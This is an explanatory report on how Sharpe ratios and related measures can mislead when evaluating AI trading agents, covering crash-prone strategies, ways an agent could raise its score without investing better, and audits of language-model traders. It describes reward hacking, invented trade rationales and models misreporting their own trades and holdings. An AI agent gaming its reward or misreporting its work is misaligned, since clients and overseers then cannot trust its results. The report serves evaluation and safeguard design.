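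Selling insurance produces returns like these. An insurer with $100 of capital might charge a premium of $1 a month for cover that pays out $51 in a disaster. It gains $1 in most months and loses $50 in a month with a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a month, the expected payout is 51 cents, so the insurer keeps 49 cents a month on average. This is a reward for bearing risk, but it is less than half the $1 a month that someone would estimate from a few years without a disaster.

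Financial markets offer many versions of this trade. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at an agreed price, so the seller collects a premium and takes the loss if the price collapses. A lender to shaky companies earns extra interest until several of them default together. If an agent has access to such assets and its training data contain no crash, the assets will look excellent and training will push the agent towards them, even if it has no plan to mislead anyone.

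The two classical rules would also put too much money into the crash-prone strategy. Suppose they divide money between that strategy and an uncorrelated share fund with a monthly excess return of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. Using data from five years without a crash, the highest-Sharpe rule would put about 97% of the money into the crash-prone strategy and the minimum-variance rule about 95%. With the true figures, they would put in 38% and 43%. Comparing an agent with these rules would therefore not reveal the danger, since all three would hold similar portfolios.

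### When the smaller loss gets the lower score

Sharpe ratios are also misleading when average excess returns are negative, because extra risk then improves the score, as it did in the language models' 2022 results in PortBench. The table shows a more extreme case from 2024, using three of the benchmark's classical portfolios. Average excess return is calculated as the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the standard deviation.

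| Portfolio | Total return | Maximum drawdown | Average excess return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | −0.82% | 1.15% | −4.81% | 1.28% | −3.76 |
| Black–Litterman | −3.51% | 9.62% | −7.26% | 7.82% | −0.93 |
| Risk parity, full covariances | 0.28% | 4.16% | −3.64% | 3.98% | −0.91 |

Black–Litterman lost over four times as much as minimum variance and had a drawdown eight times as large, yet its Sharpe ratio was much higher. Its ratio was also almost the same as that of a risk-parity portfolio that made a small gain. If the minimum-variance portfolio had kept its average return but been as volatile as Black–Litterman, its ratio would have been −4.81/7.82, or −0.62, the highest of the three.

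The Sharpe ratio of −3.76 also depends on the fixed riskless return of 4% a year that Zhao and colleagues subtract from every portfolio's return. Because this portfolio's standard deviation is only 1.28%, the subtraction alone contributes −3.13 to the ratio. Trading costs of 0.76% contribute about another −0.6, and without them the portfolio would have roughly broken even.

The standard deviation is so small because the available assets include four cash equivalents, such as a fund of Treasury bills. A minimum-variance rule that can buy nearly riskless assets will usually put most of the money there, so its Sharpe ratio is a small excess return divided by a small standard deviation. Raising the assumed riskless return by one percentage point would lower the rule's ratio by 0.78 but Black–Litterman's by only 0.13. A portfolio made up entirely of cash earning no interest would have a ratio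 of minus infinity.

Near-cash assets can also push the ratio up. In one of the benchmark's test questions, the model has to find the highest-Sharpe mix of a share fund, a commodity fund, a cryptocurrency and a Treasury bill fund. The correct answer puts 99.9% into the bill fund, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. The bill fund had earned slightly more than the assumed 4% risk-free rate, with hardly any variation, so it scores as an outstanding risky investment. Subtracting the actual bill rate for each period would remove most of this effect. Leaving cash equivalents out of the risky assets would also make minimum variance a more useful comparison. The language models beat the minimum-variance rule in 2024, but this is weak evidence of skill because they needed only a ratio above −3.76.

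*Risk aversion vs. the Omega ratio* (2017) recommends discarding negative Sharpe ratios. A negative ratio shows that the portfolio earned less than the riskless investment, but its size is not a sound way to rank portfolios. A score that subtracts risk instead of dividing by it avoids this problem. With a penalty of five times the variance, minimum variance scores −4.9% and Black–Litterman −10.3%, which matches the order most clients would choose.

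### Gains that lower the ratio

The standard deviation treats an unusually good year as risk. Suppose a strategy's excess return each year is equally likely to be −5% or 15%. Its average is 5%, its standard deviation is 10% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.50. A second strategy has the same returns, except that in one year out of twenty it earns 100% instead of 15%. Its average rises to 9.25%, but its standard deviation rises to about 23%, so its Sharpe ratio falls to about 0.40.

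| Strategy | Chance of −5% | Chance of 15% | Chance of 100% | Average | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without windfall | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| With windfall | 50% | 45% | 5% | 9.25% | 23.0% | 0.40 |

The second strategy never does worse than the first and sometimes does much better, but its Sharpe ratio is a fifth lower. An agent could therefore raise its ratio by giving up the extra gains. The differential Sharpe ratio, used as a reward in training, also penalises large gains. For the first strategy, this reward would start to fall at a gain of 25%.

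*Reward–risk ratios*, by Cheridito and Kromer, shows that every ratio of reward to deviation can violate monotonicity, the principle that more money should never lower the score. Replacing the Sharpe ratio's standard deviation with another measure of spread therefore does not solve the problem. The paper proposes families of ratios that respect monotonicity and still encourage diversification.

The Sharpe ratio's penalty on gains matters most for strategies that usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot, such as buying put options to protect against a crash. The ratio undervalues buying this insurance for the same reason that it overvalues selling it in quiet years.

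### Four other measures of loss

The Sortino ratio divides the average excess return by the downside deviation instead of the standard deviation. The downside deviation is the square root of the average squared excess return over all periods, with positive excess returns counted as zero. Researchers can also measure losses from a target other than the riskless return. In the windfall example, the downside deviation is 3.5% for both strategies, so adding the windfall raises the Sortino ratio from 1.4 to 2.6. The Sortino ratio therefore corrects the penalty on gains, but it does not correct the ranking of losing portfolios, because its numerator is still negative.

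Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. It still works when the average return isn't positive, so it correctly shows that minimum variance had a smaller worst loss than Black–Litterman. It also shows losses that build up over many months, which a measure based on single months can miss. But it depends on one episode and tends to grow with the length of the test, so a comparison needs the same dates for every strategy.

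Value at risk is the loss a portfolio has a given probability of exceeding over a given period. If the monthly 95% value at risk is 3%, the portfolio should lose more than 3% in about one month out of twenty. Programs often calculate it directly from past returns. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a health-care share fund's worst daily return in 60 days was −1.23%, and its 95% value at risk was 0.80%.

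Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average of the losses at or beyond the value at risk. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. Unlike value at risk, it depends on how bad those months are.

The crash example shows how much the measures differ and what they have in common. The middle column uses the true distribution, including the 1% chance of a crash. The last column gives typical results from a five-year test in which no crash occurs.

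| Measure | With the true probabilities | In a test without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| Annual Sortino ratio | 0.34 | 12.6 |
| Monthly value at risk, 95% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Monthly conditional value at risk, 95% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Maximum drawdown | at least 50% after a crash | 1% to 2% |

Value at risk barely changes even when the probability of a crash is known, because a crash is rarer than the 5% cutoff. Conditional value at risk reflects the crash risk, since the 50% loss makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of cases. In the crash-free test, however, every measure makes the strategy look safe. The Sortino ratio is the most misleading, because a strategy with almost no losing months has a tiny downside deviation, which inflates the ratio.

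Rules that set position sizes from recent losses have the same weakness. In one PortBench question, the largest position allowed is the client's drawdown limit divided by the one-day 99% value at risk. For a corporate bond fund whose value at risk, measured over the previous 60 days, was 0.34%, a limit of 10% gives a position of 29.4 times the client's money. The benchmark caps this multiple at 1. Without that cap, a 3.4% fall in the fund would wipe out the portfolio.

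### Testing losses that have not happened

No statistic calculated from past returns alone can reveal a crash that those returns do not contain. A stress scenario instead uses an assumed shock to estimate the portfolio's loss. The insurer's contract requires a $51 payment after a disaster, so anyone who reads it can calculate the $50 loss before a disaster happens. For a fund that has sold put options, the calculation uses an assumed market fall, say 30%, and the terms of each option.

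An agent complicates this calculation because it may trade during the crisis. Applying a sudden shock to its latest holdings shows the loss if it has no time to react. Running the agent through the scenario day by day also shows whether it sells at the bottom, buys more as prices fall, or stops working. Both tests are useful because some crashes take months and others happen overnight.

Historical crises, such as the three in PortBench's stress test, are the easiest scenarios to build. The choice of crisis affects the result. Three of the ten models broke the conservative client's 10% drawdown limit in the China shock, but nine broke it in each of the other two crises. Zhao and colleagues warn that passing these tests does not certify that a model is safe in real use.

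Invented scenarios can cover events with no close precedent, such as several markets closing at once. However, someone has to think of them, and a severe enough scenario will ruin any portfolio that takes risk. A researcher can state the scenario's conditions and report the loss for the agent and for each rule separately from the Sharpe ratio.

### When the measures agree

Researchers have a serious argument for keeping the Sharpe ratio, which is that the alternatives often produce the same ranking. Chen, He and Zhang (2011) put this thesis in the title of their article, *When all risk-adjusted performance measures are the same*. The argument depends on the shapes of the return distributions. Suppose every strategy's excess return has the form

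excess return = average + standard deviation × Z,

where Z is a random quantity with the same distribution for every strategy. The strategies may then differ in their averages and standard deviations, but not in the shape of their returns. Statisticians call such a group a location-scale family.

Within a family, the Sharpe ratio S determines the other ratios. Dividing a return by its standard deviation gives S + Z, so the Sortino ratio equals S divided by the downside deviation of S + Z. As a positive S increases, the numerator grows and the downside deviation shrinks, so the Sortino ratio increases too. Similarly, value at risk measured in standard deviations is a constant minus S. Schuhmacher and Eling (2012), in *A decision-theoretic foundation for reward-to-risk performance measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, many ratios based on downside deviation, value at risk and conditional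 value at risk increase with the Sharpe ratio. *Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility to Imply Drawdown-Based Performance Rankings* extends the argument to measures based on drawdown.

The returns do not have to be normally distributed. *On the Role of Skewness, Kurtosis, and the Location and Scale Condition* points out that high skewness and kurtosis are not enough to reject the Sharpe ratio, because strategies whose returns all have the same lopsided shape can still form a location-scale family. For portfolios, an important example is the class of elliptical distributions, which *Mean-$\rho$ portfolio selection and $\rho$-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) describes as generalisations of the normal distribution that allow heavy tails. If the assets' returns are jointly elliptical, every portfolio with fixed weights belongs to the same family. *Risk management under Omega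 measure* (2015) uses this property to prove that the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio also has the highest Omega ratio, which is the average gain above a threshold divided by the average shortfall below it, provided the threshold is the riskless return. In the paper's numerical experiments, the two measures disagreed when returns were asymmetric.

Data on real funds also support the argument. Eling and Schuhmacher (2007), in *Does the Choice of Performance Measure Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds*, found that the Sharpe ratio and other measures ranked hedge funds almost identically, although the funds' returns were far from normally distributed. A later study of 38,954 funds found the same for funds that invest in shares, bonds and property.

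*Sharper asset ranking from total drawdown durations* (2015) disputes how much such agreement proves. The location-scale argument fails when some assets have heavier tails than others, and the usual estimates overstate the Sharpe ratios of heavy-tailed assets. This bias may therefore explain why some funds rank at the top. In the paper's ranking of 3,449 US shares by a method less sensitive to extreme returns, the order changed most for shares with heavy tails.

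A more basic problem is that all the measures summarise the same sample, which can be missing the event that matters most. If the five-year test in the crash example contains no crash, the insurance seller wrongly looks excellent on every measure, so agreement between the measures doesn't make up for the missing event.

### Which agents stay in the family?

A long-only agent that trades a few broad share indexes without borrowing is likely to have a return distribution with much the same shape as a portfolio rule's. The agents of Sood and colleagues trade this way, and their paper reports enough statistics to check whether the shapes are similar.

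| Measure | PPO agents | Mean-variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| Sortino ratio | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| Omega ratio | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Daily value at risk | 1.52% | 1.81% |
| Skewness | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| Kurtosis | 2.71 | 2.68 |

The agents lead on the first four measures, and the shapes of the two distributions are similar. The Sortino ratio is about 1.48 times the Sharpe ratio for both strategies, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison. The value-at-risk figures add even less. They closely match the average daily return minus two standard deviations, which suggests the software calculated them from those two numbers rather than from the actual worst days. The agents do not lead on maximum drawdown, which was the same for both strategies.

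Moving in and out of the market can change the shape of an agent's return distribution. Suppose daily share returns are normal with an average close to zero, and an agent holds shares on a random half of the days and cash on the rest. On one day in a hundred, the agent loses more than 2.9 standard deviations of its own returns, compared with 2.3 for an investor who always holds shares. The two could have the same Sharpe ratio but different values at risk.

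Bet sizes that depend on earlier results can also make returns lopsided, even when the asset's own returns are symmetric. In the earlier two-period example, the fixed plan raised the stake after a loss. The four equally likely results for an investor starting with $100 are:

| Policy | Two gains | Gain, then loss | Loss, then gain | Two losses | Sharpe ratio over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
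| Plan fixed at the start | $155.20 | $115.20 | $115.20 | $55.20 | 0.286 |
| Equilibrium policy | $160.00 | $110.00 | $110.00 | $60.00 | 0.283 |

The fixed plan has a slightly higher Sharpe ratio but a larger worst loss, and its results have a skewness of −0.41, compared with zero for the equilibrium policy. Raising the stake after a loss makes it more likely that the agent will still end with a moderate gain after one bad period, but makes the result worse after two. Over many periods, this can produce a long run of steady gains followed by a very large loss, much like selling insurance. An agent can learn to do this from an ordinary mean-variance objective, even if it trades only shares.

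When an agent can trade options, risky loans or a mix of very different asset classes, its returns fall further outside any common family of distributions. Smetters and Zhang show that a measure for ranking such investments must generally depend on the investor's preferences. Two clients who both know the true probabilities can therefore reasonably disagree about which of two agents is better. A researcher testing such an agent needs to know how much the client would pay to avoid a rare disaster, and the Sharpe ratio has no parameter for this.

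## Can an agent raise its Sharpe ratio without investing better?

An agent, like a human fund manager, can raise its Sharpe ratio without making better forecasts. It can change the distribution of its returns, vary how much risk it takes over time, or hold assets whose recorded prices understate their risk. The danger is greater when researchers train an agent on the ratio, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, whether or not the gain comes from skill. Selecting the agent with the highest ratio has a similar effect, since an agent that happens to use such a trick is more likely to come first. Machine-learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a reward in ways its designer did not intend.

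### Giving up gains and adding to losses

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the pattern of returns with the highest possible Sharpe ratio when an investor can trade options freely. As a simplified example, a market has three possible outcomes and a zero interest rate, and investors can buy or sell a contract on each outcome that pays $1 if it occurs. One outcome is a crash, which has a probability of only 10%, but its contract costs 20 cents because people pay extra for protection.

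| Outcome | Probability | Price of $1 | Market fund | Reshaped fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10% | $0.20 | −30% | −39% |
| Normal | 60% | $0.60 | 0% | 6% |
| Boom | 30% | $0.20 | 30% | 21% |
| Average | | | 6% | 6% |
| Standard deviation | | | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | | | 0.33 | 0.37 |

An investor with $100 in the market fund sells two contracts for $1.80 each, one that pays $9 in a crash and one that pays $9 in a boom. The investor spends the $3.60 on contracts that pay $6 in a normal year. The average return stays the same and the standard deviation falls, so the Sharpe ratio rises by a tenth. The investor has no information that others lack, and now loses more in a crash.

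The general solution starts from the fact that, for a given average, the ratio is highest when the average squared return is lowest. Minimising that square, subject to the contracts costing nothing overall, gives

return in an outcome = average × [1 + (1 − price/probability) / S*²],

where S*, the highest possible Sharpe ratio, satisfies

S*² = sum of (price²/probability) − 1.

Here S*² is 0.04/0.1 + 0.36/0.6 + 0.04/0.3 − 1, or 0.133. Under the formula, the losses fall where protection is most expensive relative to the probability of needing it, which is usually in a crash.

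An agent can get most of the gain with ordinary options. In an example from Goetzmann and colleagues, an index fund has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and the best possible set of options raises it to 0.748. Call options give their buyers the right to buy the index at an agreed price, and selling them on 84% of the holding raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling both calls and puts raises it to 0.743. The investor would then earn about 22% if the index rose 30%, but lose about 75% if it fell 30%.

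These gains are for ratios based on yearly returns. With monthly returns, the best possible improvement on the same index falls from 18.6% to 1.4%, so an agent scored on daily returns could raise its true ratio very little this way. The bigger risk is still a short test that happens to contain no crash.

Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a press account suggesting that the fund had sold put options on US share indexes. One of its investors, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

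### Changing exposure after good or bad results

An agent with a poor record can raise its Sharpe ratio by changing the size of its positions for part of a test. Doubling every position for the whole test would leave the ratio unchanged.

Suppose an agent's excess returns averaged 1% per period in the first half of a test, with a standard deviation of 10%. In the second half, its true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 per period, whatever the size of its positions. At its usual exposure, its expected excess return is 5% per period, with a standard deviation of 10%.

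| Exposure in second half | Average in second half | Standard deviation in second half | Ratio for whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.29 |
| Doubled | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.33 |
| About four times | 20.2% | 40.4% | 0.34 |

The variance for the whole test is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. With returns in percent and the usual exposure, it is (101 + 125)/2 − 3² = 104, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 3/10.2, or 0.29. With four times the exposure in the second half, the variance is (101 + 2,040)/2 − 10.6² = 958, and the ratio is 10.6/31.0, or 0.34. The agent invests no better in the second half than before. Its larger positions raise the ratio by giving the better half more weight, and the client bears four times the risk in that half.

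Goetzmann and colleagues derive the best exposure for any record with a positive average. If S₁ is the ratio so far and S₂ the ratio the agent can achieve from now on, the agent should aim for

later average = earlier average × (1 + 1/S₁²) / (1 + 1/S₂²).

In the example, this is 1% × 101/5, or 20.2%. If the average so far is negative, the ratio keeps rising however far the agent increases its exposure. With enough exposure, an agent with the same prospects could then bring its overall ratio close to 0.33, however much it had lost in the first half.

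The formula may give a lower level of risk after a good start. If the first half had an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 10%, the agent should cut its exposure by a fifth, which raises the overall ratio only from 0.728 to 0.734. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a more drastic version, in which a manager protects a lucky gain by moving entirely into riskless assets. In this example, that would lower the overall ratio to 0.58.

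*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* likewise finds that strategies designed to maximise the ratio tend to take more risk after bad results and less after good ones. It also finds that a manager who maximises the ratio over a short horizon can significantly harm an investor with a slightly longer one. The evidence from real funds is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and a later study that disputes this using daily data. Managers who fall behind may also take risks to overtake their rivals, which would produce the same pattern even if no one were trying to raise a Sharpe ratio.

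### Smoothed prices

Some assets, such as property and private loans, trade so rarely that someone has to estimate their value. If the estimates adjust slowly, a fund that holds these assets reports each gain or loss over several months. Its average return barely changes, but its standard deviation falls.

Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov published the standard model of this effect in 2004. In their model, the reported return is a weighted average of the true returns for the current and previous months, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 50% for this month, 30% for last month and 20% for the month before. If true returns are independent, the reported variance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of the true variance, so the reported standard deviation is 62% of the true one. A true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.20 is therefore reported as 0.32.

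Multiplying by √12 turns these into annual ratios of 0.69 and 1.12. But smoothing makes the reported returns correlated, at 0.55 between consecutive months and 0.26 between months two apart. Using these correlations to calculate the annual standard deviation lowers the reported ratio to about 0.72, which removes most of the false gain.

A trading agent normally can't set asset valuations itself, but it can learn to prefer assets with smoothed prices because they have higher Sharpe ratios in its training data. A backtest makes this problem worse if it lets the agent buy or sell at an old price that no real trader would accept.

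### Do trained agents learn these tricks?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which agents were trained on a Sharpe-type reward, allowed to trade options or borrow, and then tested to see whether they learned these strategies. The case that they would rests mainly on theory and the behaviour of human fund managers. Several recent studies provide indirect evidence.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Trade-R1* how a financial reward can rise while the reasoning behind the trades gets worse. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose Chinese shares from daily news. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of the CSI 300, after costs. A second model scored from 0 to 1 how well the news, the agent's reasoning and its decision agreed. The table gives averages over five seeds for a test from July to October 2025.

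| Measure | Before training | After training on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, Chinese shares | 2.79 | 3.03 |
| Agreement score, Chinese shares | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Sharpe ratio, US shares | 2.18 | 1.71 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised shares that did well in the training period and invented reasons for buying them. The lower Sharpe ratio on US shares, which were not in its training data, fits that explanation. But the model was rewarded for excess return, so this is not a case of gaming the Sharpe ratio. An annualised Sharpe ratio from a four-month test has a standard error of about 1.7, far more than either change in the table, so the fall in the agreement score is the stronger result.

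The same study found a loophole in a reward meant to prevent this. The reward was the return multiplied by the agreement score, so a low score made a loss count for less. The average score was 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones, which Sun and colleagues interpret as the model avoiding the penalty. But the model could not know in advance which trades would lose, so the gap could also exist because poorly supported trades lost more often. A revised reward, which made losses count for more when the reasoning was poor, raised the score on losing trades to 0.97.

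*Deep Learning for Options Trading* (2024) comes closer to the theory, because it trained neural networks directly on the Sharpe ratio. The networks bought and sold straddles, which combine a put and a call on the same share and gain when its price moves sharply in either direction. Before trading costs, the best network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 on later data, compared with 0.70 for always buying straddles. It also made money more often, but it lost briefly in the crash of early 2020, when always buying gained sharply. Its downside deviation was 72% of its standard deviation, compared with 55% for always buying, so its returns were less tilted towards large gains.

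Selling insurance would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary mix of bought and sold straddles. The network's maximum drawdown was 27%, compared with 29% for always buying. The study was not designed to detect gaming.

Access to options does not by itself lead an agent to sell insurance, since other options agents have learned the opposite pattern. The agent in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) learned to pay for crash protection, and its payoff in a crash was more than three times that of the best fixed hedge ratio. In *SOTA* (2026), an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 won only 29% of its trades, but its profit-to-loss ratio was 4.68.

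An agent can adjust its exposure in response to its record only if it can observe or infer that record. Sood and colleagues' agents did not observe the running averages used in their reward, which made this strategy harder to learn. Tang and colleagues point out that redesigned rewards often require researchers to give the agent more information about its long-term objective. That information can help the agent learn the intended goal, but it may also include what the agent needs to raise a poor score without investing better.

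### A measure that is harder to game

*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, 2007) finds that gaming can substantially distort popular performance measures even when trading costs are high. It proposes an alternative measure, designed so that an investor without special information cannot expect to raise it by departing from the benchmark portfolio.

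The derivation starts with g, the growth of the portfolio in one period relative to a riskless investment:

g = (1 + return) / (1 + riskless return).

The score averages some function of g over all periods. Because each period enters separately, the agent has no reason to change its exposure after a poor record. The function must rise with g, so that more money is always better, and curve downwards, so that risk without extra return lowers the score. Rácz explains that also requiring consistency with standard models of market prices leads to a power function, g^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the client's risk aversion.

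An average of powers is hard to interpret, so the last step converts it into a yearly return. Let Θ be the steady yearly return above the riskless rate that would give the same average, and let Δt be the length of a period in years. Setting e^(Θ × Δt × (1−γ)) equal to the average of g^(1−γ) and taking logarithms gives

Θ = ln(average of g^(1−γ)) / [(1 − γ) × Δt].

For the market fund in the three-outcome example, with γ = 2 and periods of one year, the average is 0.1/0.70 + 0.6/1.00 + 0.3/1.30 = 0.974. Its logarithm is −0.027, and dividing that by −1 gives a score of 2.7%.

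| Measure | Market fund | Reshaped fund |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Θ with γ = 2 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Θ with γ = 3 | 0.9% | −0.4% |
| Θ with γ = 4 | −0.9% | −3.6% |

The reshaped fund has the higher Sharpe ratio but the lower Θ in all three cases. A drawback of Θ, which the table also shows, is that someone has to choose γ. A client with γ = 2 prefers the market fund to riskless bills, but one with γ = 4 would rather hold bills than put everything in either fund. Rácz reports that earlier work used values between 2 and 4, while empirical estimates range from 0.2 to 10.

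Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the measure also depends on the size of the positions. For small returns, it is approximately the average excess return minus γ/2 times the variance, which is what the mean-variance rule maximizes for a stated risk aversion. In the two-half example, suppose each period has two equally likely outcomes, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below. With γ = 3, quadrupling the exposure in the second half lowers the score for the whole test from 1.5% to 0.3% per period. With γ = 2, it raises the score from 2.0% to 3.2%, because a client with that risk aversion would want larger positions in the second half regardless of the results in the first.

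The "manipulation-proof" measure can still overstate performance when reported prices are false or the test period lacks an event such as a crash. Rácz states that smoothing reported returns cannot improve the score, but smoothing lowers reported variance, which does raise it. If the fund in the smoothing example has a true monthly standard deviation of 3%, smoothing raises Θ with γ = 3 from about 5.6% to 6.6% a year, an increase of 18%, compared with 62% for the uncorrected Sharpe ratio. The measure also gives the crash-prone strategy of the previous section about 12% a year in a test without a crash, although the strategy's true score is about −6%.

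Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, a warning sign based on this measure. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the fund's reported mix of return and variance. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a doubt ratio above 150, and other statistical tests flagged 27 of those 34 as suspicious. An honest fund that holds mostly near-cash assets could also have a very high doubt ratio, so a high value is a reason to examine a fund rather than proof of manipulation.

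A payment scheme can be flawed even if the performance measure behind it is sound. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after losses does not stop unskilled managers from earning fees meant for skilled ones. The same problem could affect a company that earns performance fees from its trading agent.

### What long-only limits prevent

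The main reply to these concerns is that most agents in published comparisons cannot use the most powerful tricks. They trade shares or broad funds and cannot trade options, borrow or sell short. An agent that must stay fully invested in similar shares has little room to change its exposure.

Loosening an agent's trading limits does not always raise its Sharpe ratio. *Exploratory Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with Regime-Switching Market Dynamics* (2025) tested trained agents over 24 ten-year windows. When the researchers tripled the limit on position size, one version's ratio fell from 5.93 to 3.73, and most versions did better with short sales banned. But these agents had a mean-variance objective, which did not directly reward them for exploiting the Sharpe ratio.

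A long-only agent can still raise its Sharpe ratio in several ways without investing better. If it usually keeps half its money in cash, it can double its exposure without borrowing. In the earlier example, doubling raises the ratio from 0.294 to 0.335, which is most of the gain that unlimited borrowing would give. Moving from bonds into cryptocurrencies can have a similar effect even if the agent never holds cash.

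An agent can also imitate an option seller by buying shares as their prices fall and selling as they rise, much like the earlier plan of raising the stake after a loss. It may also be able to take on crash risk directly by buying a fund that sells options or lends to weak companies. Goetzmann and colleagues cite evidence that the returns on small-company shares slightly resemble those from selling puts on the market.

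Position limits don't prevent or correct errors in the data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) deliberately gave a trading strategy access to future information. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test, which does not correct for leaked data. To prevent such leaks, the paper's system restricts its agent to approved tools that exclude future data. Position limits also don't stop a researcher from choosing the best of many runs.

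To check whether an agent adjusts its risk in response to its past results, a researcher can run the trained agent twice with the same market data and current holdings, changing only the past results it observes. If the agent takes more risk after the worse results, it may have learned to do so to raise a low score. It may also be following its mandate, because a client with a fixed wealth target may want larger positions after a loss.

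## What misconduct and wider harm can a good score hide?

Two agents can have identical returns, and therefore identical Sharpe ratios, even if one trades on published news and the other on a leaked merger plan. A longer return series may reveal tail risk, such as a crash that did not occur during a five-year test, but it would not expose the use of the leaked plan, because returns do not show how an agent earned them.

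| Problem | Effect on the agent's measured return | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False report of a trade | none | the report compared with the account |
| Broken limit | up or down | proposed and final positions |
| Illegal method | often up | the information the agent had when it traded |
| Losses borne by others | often up | prices and other traders' results |

Illegal methods and harm to others are especially awkward for a ranking, because they can raise the score.

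### An audit of 1,070 trading points

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited the individual decisions of 13 language models. The models traded ten stocks from the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Each had a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade three times a day for 82 trading days, from March to June 2026. They could not sell short or put more than half the account into one stock. Of the 3,198 decisions, 1,070 included trades that the researchers annotated, and the paper calls these "trading points". One model, GPT-5.1, never traded.

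The audit has eight checks of three kinds:

- Execution checks compare the agent's report, its order and the simulator's response with the actual change in its holdings.
- Evidence checks look for invented or distorted sources, and for important facts that the agent ignored. Annotators listed the important facts before seeing the trade, using only material available at the time.
- Account checks compare the agent's statements about its cash, holdings and profits with the ledger, and test whether successive trades in a share make sense together.

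A trading point has an audit gap if it fails any check or if its records are too incomplete to show whether it passed. Of the 1,070 points, 781 (72.99%) had a gap. Of those, 751 were confirmed failures, and the other 30, less than 3% of all points, had incomplete records.

This figure is not a rate of misconduct. Evidence gaps, which occurred at 66.7% of trading points, include poor analysis, such as justifying a purchase by a company's rising revenue while ignoring a large loss in the same document. False descriptions of trades would worry a client more. They were less common, though some models produced many. Qwen3 235B's descriptions of its trades disagreed with its trading account at 25% of its trading points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made wrong or unverifiable statements about its own account at 49%.

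| Account | Return | Sharpe ratio | Trading points with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.84% | 1.79 | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.00% | 1.05 | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.53% | 2.23 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.43% | −0.11 | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.59% | −2.06 | 76.2% |
| Equal weight, bought and held | 1.66% | 0.33 | not applicable |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the most profitable account, with gaps at 68.3% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the fewest gaps and lost money. Across the 12 models that traded, the correlation between Sharpe ratio and gap rate was about 0.01, so anyone choosing a model by its Sharpe ratio in this test would have learned nothing about its gap rate. A real relationship could still have gone unnoticed, because the test had only 82 days of returns and one run per model.

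Better models may solve part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues later ran the newer GPT-6 Sol on the same period, none of its 96 trades had execution or account gaps, but 41 had evidence gaps.

### Replaying the accounts without the flagged trades

The researchers also recalculated each account as if the flagged trades had never happened. They kept the other trades at their original times, and in their original amounts where cash and holdings allowed. Removing every flagged trade raised the 12 models' average return from 3.95% to 11.59% and their average Sharpe ratio from 0.78 to 1.30.

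The evidence that badly justified trades lose money is weak. The audit's removals raised the average return by 7.6 percentage points, but removing the same numbers of purchases and sales at random raised it by 4.9. In 95% of the random trials the change lay between −0.9 and 11.1 points, so the audit's result was well within the range of chance. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the audit's removals did significantly better than random removal on only one of 16 measures, which was return relative to maximum drawdown when the researchers removed trades with evidence gaps.

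Removing trades can raise returns for other reasons, as it did for GPT-6 Sol. Without its 41 flagged trades, its return rises from 4.85% to 38.28%. But 28 of those trades were sales, so the replayed account kept shares that the model had sold, and its maximum drawdown rose from 8.2% to 15.0%. When the researchers removed only the 36 confirmed failures, one company's shares accounted for more than the entire improvement in return.

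The researchers also labelled the trades in the replay after the period had ended, and they had no separate period on which to test the filter. If an auditor had blocked a trade at the time, the agent would have seen a different account the next day and might have traded differently from then on.

### Good results from faulty decisions

An agent's returns can look good even when it bases its decisions on false information. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) introduced faults into one part of a trading agent at a time, such as its information, its plan or its record of what it owned. They found that a small fault could spread through later decisions and leave the whole portfolio concentrated in a few shares, with large losses.

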